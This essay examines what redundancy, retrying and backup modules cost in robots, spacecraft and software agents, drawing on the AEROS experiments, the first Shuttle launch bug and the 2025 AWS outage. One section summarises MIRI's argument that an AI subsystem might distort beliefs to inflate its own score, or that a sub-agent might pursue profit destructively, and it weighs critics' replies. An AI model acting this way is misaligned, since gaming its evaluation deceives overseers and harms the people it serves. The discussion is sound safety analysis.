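AEROS, a robot controller, checks the world before each decision. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026, *AEROS*) tested it on a simulated robot arm that made dumplings, cleaned a table and fetched an object. The controller's planner works much like Nilsson's rules. After each skill the robot carries out, the planner checks a few facts, such as whether the dumpling is wrapped, and lists only the steps that remain.

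In one test, aligning the dumpling wrapper failed 30 per cent of the time. The robot succeeded in 70 of 100 trials when it followed a fixed plan, and in all 100 when it replanned after each step. The researchers then raised the skills' failure rate. AEROS succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time at a failure rate of 70 per cent, and 82.3 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. Two other designs, limited to about three tries, succeeded only 27.7 per cent of the time at the 90 per cent failure rate.

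Much of this may be the effect of trying more often. If a skill fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and three tries, this gives 27.1 per cent, almost exactly the score of the other two designs. For AEROS, 16 tries fit the results well:

| Chance that a skill fails | AEROS | 1 − p¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Over 99% | 99.7% |
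| 80% | 97% | 97.2% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 81.5% |

The number 16 is chosen to fit, but it is plausible. AEROS allows ten rounds of planning, and it can retry some skills within a round. (The paper is inconsistent about whether any trial ever used up the ten rounds.)

The researchers also tested a version that kept its retries but didn't plan again. It succeeded in 97 per cent of the dumpling trials and 86 per cent of the table trials. By the paper's limits and failure rates for those skills, retrying alone should succeed 97.3 per cent of the time with three tries at a 30 per cent failure rate, and 84 per cent with two tries at 40 per cent. A fairer test of continuous planning would give every design the same number of tries.

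Planning again is still useful, because the robot has to notice that a step failed before it can repeat it, and something may have changed in the meantime. But these experiments, all run in simulation, mostly measure persistence. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that if the central agent crashes, the whole system stops because no other part can take control.

### Unlucky or broken

The simulated skills failed at random, so each retry could succeed. With a permanent fault, such as a burned-out gripper motor, the probability of failure p is 1 and every retry fails. If the gripper is broken on 5 per cent of jobs, retrying can't raise the success rate above 95 per cent, just as extra copies can't remove failures that all the copies share.

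An agent can use its run of failures to judge which case it is in. Let q be the chance, before the first try, that the part is broken. After k failures in a row, the chance is

q / (q + (1 − q) × pᵏ)

Suppose a gripper has a 1 per cent chance of being broken at the start (q = 1 per cent) and normally fails 30 per cent of the time. The chance that it's broken rises to 27 per cent after three failures in a row and 81 per cent after five. By then, the robot should try another method, such as pushing the object or asking for help. If the gripper normally fails 90 per cent of the time, even 16 failures in a row raise the chance to only 5 per cent. A breakdown is therefore harder to detect in an unreliable part, and the agent wastes many more tries before it has good reason to switch.

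Retrying also has to be safe. A robot arm that fails to wrap a dumpling can start again, but a robot that dispenses a dose of medicine and misses the confirmation should check whether the dose came out before dispensing another.

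## Costs the traits impose together

Each of the three traits has its own drawbacks, such as extra hardware, the messages a group needs to reach agreement, or the indecision of an agent that reconsiders too often. Combining the traits creates further problems. Backups hide faults, because an agent that retries until something works, or quietly switches to another module, gives its owner little reason to suspect that a part has failed. Extra modules interact in ways nobody planned, and an agent that works around every loss is hard to study or change.

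### Faults that stay hidden

Suppose a robot needs at least one of two units, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, independently of the other. If a technician checks both units every month and replaces any dead one, the robot loses the function only if both fail in the same month. Over two years, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − 0.01²)²⁴ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 per cent

Without checks, a dead unit stays dead until the other one fails too. The chance that both fail at some point in the two years is

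(1 − 0.99²⁴)² ≈ 0.214² ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 per cent

The hardware is the same in both cases, but the risk is 19 times as high without inspection.

| Inspection | Chance that both units are dead at once within two years |
|---|---|
| Every month | 0.24% |
| Every three months | 0.7% |
| Every six months | 1.4% |
| Every month, but unable to detect a fifth of faults | 1.2% |
| Never | 4.6% |

A frequent check that can't detect some faults is therefore about as good as a perfect check done rarely. Some faults are very hard to detect because a failed part gives the same reading as a healthy one. NASA describes this problem in the Space Shuttle's rate gyros, which measure how fast the craft is turning. In orbit the Shuttle normally turned very little, so a healthy gyro read almost the same as one that had failed at zero. Even four gyros couldn't reveal the fault. If two had failed this way, the next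 turn would have produced two zeros and two correct readings, and the system might have shut out a healthy gyro.

Faults can also go unnoticed in idle backups. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the Boeing 737's rudder control, in which one slide did most of the work and a second was held in reserve. In 1995 the US aviation regulator pointed out that the second slide could fail silently and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

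The simplest remedy is to use the backup regularly. If a robot steers by its main planner on odd days and its spare on even days, a failure in either one becomes apparent within two days. A backup that is much slower or riskier to use needs a separate test instead.

### Monitors and deliberate faults

Monitoring adds parts that can also fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business in October 2025. At one stage, automatic health checks tested new servers before the network had finished connecting them. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back. This work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic switch that removed more capacity. Engineers returned the healthy equipment to service by turning the switch off.

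AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, could remove after failed checks. The limit may leave some failed servers in use, but it caps the damage from a faulty monitor. If most of an agent's parts appear to fail at the same moment, a faulty monitor is a likely explanation.

Fault injection can test how well an agent recovers, but the number of tests needed depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Johnson and Butler (1991), in *Design for Validation*, work through an example with two processors, where the second takes over if the first fails. Let x be the chance that a given processor fails during a ten-hour mission, and C the fraction of single faults from which the system recovers. The chance of losing the system is roughly

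x² + 2x(1 − C)

With x = 0.001, a target of two in a million requires C to be above 0.9995. Johnson and Butler calculate that establishing this takes about 20,000 injected faults, or 14 days at one fault a minute. A five-processor system with a target of one in a billion would need more than a million injections, which would take almost 1.9 years without a break.

Some recommend choosing a design simple enough for a mathematical proof that no single fault can stop it, even if another design performs better, though they accept that the proof may start from wrong requirements or assumptions. For a less critical agent, testing is much more practical. If a hospital robot only has to recover from 95 per cent of faults, and it recovers from all 59 faults injected at random, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the requirement.

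A backup that passes a test may still be unable to carry a full load. Brooker notes that a standby database starts with empty caches, so it may perform quite differently from the one it replaces. He adds that cost-cutting can remove the spare capacity the standby needs. Deliberately causing failures in a running system helps, but engineers usually can't test the largest failures continuously this way.

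### New parts, new interactions

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in certain systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that the parts of these systems can interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and that a change in one part rapidly affects others. Perrow thought that trying to make such systems safer would add complexity and so make accidents more likely.

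The number of possible interactions grows quickly as modules are added. Seven modules form 21 pairs, but duplicating each one gives 14 modules and 91 pairs, not counting the arbiters that choose between copies. Most pairs will never cause trouble, but someone has to work out which ones can.

An added safety part can also cause an accident directly. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

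Removing a single critical module can have a similar effect. Johnson and Butler describe an experimental F-16 fighter whose designers left its three computer channels unsynchronised because they believed lightning or interference was more likely to disable synchronised channels together. In flight tests, many of the anomalies came from unexpected interactions between the channels and the system that managed the redundancy.

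Redundancy also changes how people behave. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons: an added guard can create a shared failure, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. After fitting a third obstacle sensor, a hospital might likewise raise its robots' speed from 1 to 1.5 metres a second, which would make their braking distance 2.25 times as long.

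In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it outweighs the benefit of extra guards at real sites.

Dulac and colleagues reply that Perrow considered only redundancy as a way of making systems safer. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts. For example, plugs of different shapes prevent wiring errors without adding a module that could fail. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so somebody can correct a mistake in one place before it spreads. This is a good answer to Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, but it doesn't address most of his criticism of redundancy.

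### The first Shuttle launch attempt

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Space Shuttle was due to launch, its backup flight software failed to start. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) traces the problem to a timing fault in the primary software.

The Space Shuttle ran identical primary software on four computers so that three could still vote after one failed. The Shuttle had to keep working fully after one failure and return safely after a second. A fifth computer ran separately written software, which NASA added in case one bug stopped all four. This computer kept up with the flight by monitoring the primary computers' data traffic, and ignored any data line with unexpected traffic so that a faulty primary system couldn't corrupt it.

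The four primary computers also had to use the same time. If each had read the clock, they would have gotten slightly different values and might have acted on different cycles. They instead took the time from the next entry in their queue of scheduled tasks, which was identical in all four. Only the first computer switched on was supposed to find the queue empty and use the clock.

The fault developed in four steps:

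1. About two years before the flight, programmers changed the start-up sequence to use a shared routine. The routine put an entry in the queue, so the queue was no longer empty.
2. A year later, they lengthened a delay in that routine to fix an unrelated overload. The entry was now further in the future, which created a 1 in 67 chance of trouble at start-up.
3. When the first computer started, 30 hours before the planned launch, it mistook the entry for the current time. The start time it had calculated for its regular tasks appeared to have passed, so it moved them back by one cycle.
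4. A few tasks kept the original timing and now ran one cycle ahead of the rest. The backup treated their traffic as noise and stopped listening to two of the four groups of data lines.

Restarting the computers cleared the fault, and the Shuttle launched two days late. The engineers didn't find the full explanation until about eight hours after the launch.

The case supports the claim that redundancy creates new interactions. The shared queue was meant to keep the copies identical, and the listening rule was meant to keep the backup independent. Even the difference between the two programs caused difficulty, because the backup gave each task a fixed time slot while the primary software let urgent tasks interrupt others.

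The bug doesn't show that the Shuttle would have been safer without a backup. The primary software had run well for almost 30 hours, and Garman says the bug was not critical to the flight. He reports that people on the project still disagreed about whether the backup had increased overall reliability, partly because developing it had complicated work on the primary software.

The fault was also hard to find by testing. It had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each start-up, so testers would have needed about 200 complete start-ups for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and most simulations skipped the full start-up to save money. One laboratory apparently encountered the fault about four months before the flight, but nobody recognised it.

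### Preparing for the expected faults

In 1999, Jean Carlson and John Doyle argued that systems optimised to withstand expected faults become fragile to unexpected ones. Their best-known example is a forest whose manager places firebreaks where sparks usually fall. Fires there stay small, but a fire that starts where sparks are rare can burn a huge area.

Suppose engineers have 11 weeks to prepare a robot's responses to two faults, A and B, and fault A is 100 times as common as fault B. The robot's recovery time from each fault, in minutes, is 60 divided by the number of weeks the engineers spend on that fault.

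| Weeks spent on A and B | Recovery from A | Recovery from B | Average as expected | Average if A and B become equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 6.0 min | 60 min | 6.5 min | 33.0 min |
| 9 and 2 | 6.7 min | 30 min | 6.9 min | 18.3 min |
| 5.5 and 5.5 | 10.9 min | 10.9 min | 10.9 min | 10.9 min |

The first row has the lowest average if the engineers are right about which fault is common. If they are wrong, it is three times as bad as an even split.

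In 2002, Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer objected that a designer can avoid most of the extreme losses by giving up a little average performance. In the second row, for example, moving one week from A to B halves the longest recovery and adds less than half a minute to the average. This kind of fragility therefore comes from optimising the average too hard, and a system can tolerate common faults without it. The argument also assumes a fixed budget. A general method such as trying many gaits can help with faults its designers never listed.

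Unexpected faults can defeat good redundancy. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped after it flew into volcanic ash. Downer reports that the industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted at a lower altitude and the aircraft landed safely. The training is close to an example of the trade-off, because confidence in the engines had led the industry to prepare pilots for the wrong fault. The engine failure isn't an example, because having four engines didn't make the aircraft more vulnerable to ash than having one.

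### Modules at cross purposes

Splitting an agent into independent modules also leaves each one pursuing only part of the agent's goal. In *Subsystem Alignment*, an essay from the AI research institute MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) argue that such modules may work against each other. They imagine an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, distorting the beliefs may be easier for it than improving the results.

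In a more dramatic example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent with a large goal creates a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The sub-agent might propose plans that make money but destroy everything else the agent values. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its subsystems staying equally powerful. They also point out that a search for good solutions can produce modules with unintended aims, which are harder to guard against than modules somebody designed.

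They concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents with goals is "not particularly realistic". In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah questions the assumption that sub-agents will have long-term goals, since a module can work on a subgoal for a limited time, with limited actions or using only familiar strategies. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argues that engineers can often restrict what a module can output. Even a very capable module can't do much harm if it can only choose which items to show a user. Davidmanheim replies that the problem remains if nobody can give a module the full objective, however clever or simple the module is.

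These criticisms weaken the argument for simple modules with narrow outputs. They help less when a module has to make open-ended plans.

Modules can also conflict without having goals of their own, as they did at the start of the AWS outage. AWS kept a directory of network addresses for its DynamoDB database. One program produced plans for the directory, and three identical programs, called Enactors, applied them independently from different locations. Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but only before it started.

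While one unusually slow Enactor worked through an old plan, another applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its earlier check was out of date. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in that region. None of the three Enactors could repair the directory after that, so engineers had to correct it by hand. Customers had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours, and knock-on problems lasted until the following afternoon.

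Each Enactor was following its own instructions. With only one Enactor, there would have been no conflict, but updates would have stopped whenever it failed. The Enactors could also have avoided the conflict if each had repeated its check as it overwrote a plan, in a single step that no other Enactor could interrupt. An agent with several independent modules most needs this kind of continuous updating just before one module takes an action that affects the others.

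### Why removing a part may reveal little

Disabling a part is a poor way to find out what it does if the agent compensates for the loss. Suppose part A adds 10 points to a result and other parts restore 7 of them when A is missing, while part B adds 3 points and has no backup. Removing either one lowers the result by 3, so the test makes them look equally important.

Self-repair causes this problem in language models. McGrath and colleagues found that, except in the late layers, a layer's direct contribution to the answer correlated only weakly with the effect of removing it. When a later layer compensated for a removed one, they couldn't tell whether it had replaced the information the removed layer supplied or had only restored the score. They suggest removing several parts at once to find out.

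Recording what every other part does before and after the removal is more informative, and McGrath and colleagues did this for each layer. It requires access to the agent's internals. It also requires many repetitions, because the effect varied considerably with the output they substituted for the removed layer's.

Compensation can also undo a deliberate change. In Parker's robot teams, if somebody tells one robot to stop unloading a truck but doesn't tell its teammate, the teammate will eventually take over. Similarly, if a hospital wants its robot to avoid a lift but changes only the main planner, a backup planner may still use the lift. The restriction has to apply at a point that every method passes through, such as a final check on commands to the motors. The designer has a good reason to want this check even though it is a single critical module.

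Agents that people designed from scratch can be hard to change too. The Shuttle's timing fault came from two apparently harmless edits, and Garman says no analysis tool of the time could have found the connection between them. He asked researchers for ways to modify software reliably at little cost, which he considered more urgent than rules for writing perfect programs.

### Which cost matters most

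Whether the traits are worth their combined drawbacks depends on who can repair the agent, how much harm a failure would do and how often somebody changes the design. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) sets much stricter requirements for the electronics of crewed vehicles than for those of uncrewed ones, so a crewed spacecraft may need complexity that would be wasteful in a delivery robot. Even spacecraft designers can't add parts freely. *Evolution of shuttle avionics redundancy management/fault tolerance* reports that weight, cost and schedule limited the Shuttle's redundancy, and that subtle interactions between flight control and the filter that selected among redundant inputs were potentially catastrophic.

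The table gives a judgement for three typical cases.

| Agent | Cost that weighs most | Why | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap robot | Hidden faults | Regular inspection may cost more than the spare parts, so dead backups stay in place | Use main and backup modules in turn, so that a dead one shows up in daily work |
| Spacecraft | Unplanned interactions | Rare timing faults can escape testing, and repair after launch is difficult or impossible | Keep connections few and simple, and test complete start-ups and switchovers |
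| Software agent | Difficulty of tracing and changing behaviour | Copies cost little, so they multiply, and developers change the program often | Record which module caused each action, and put restrictions where every method must pass |
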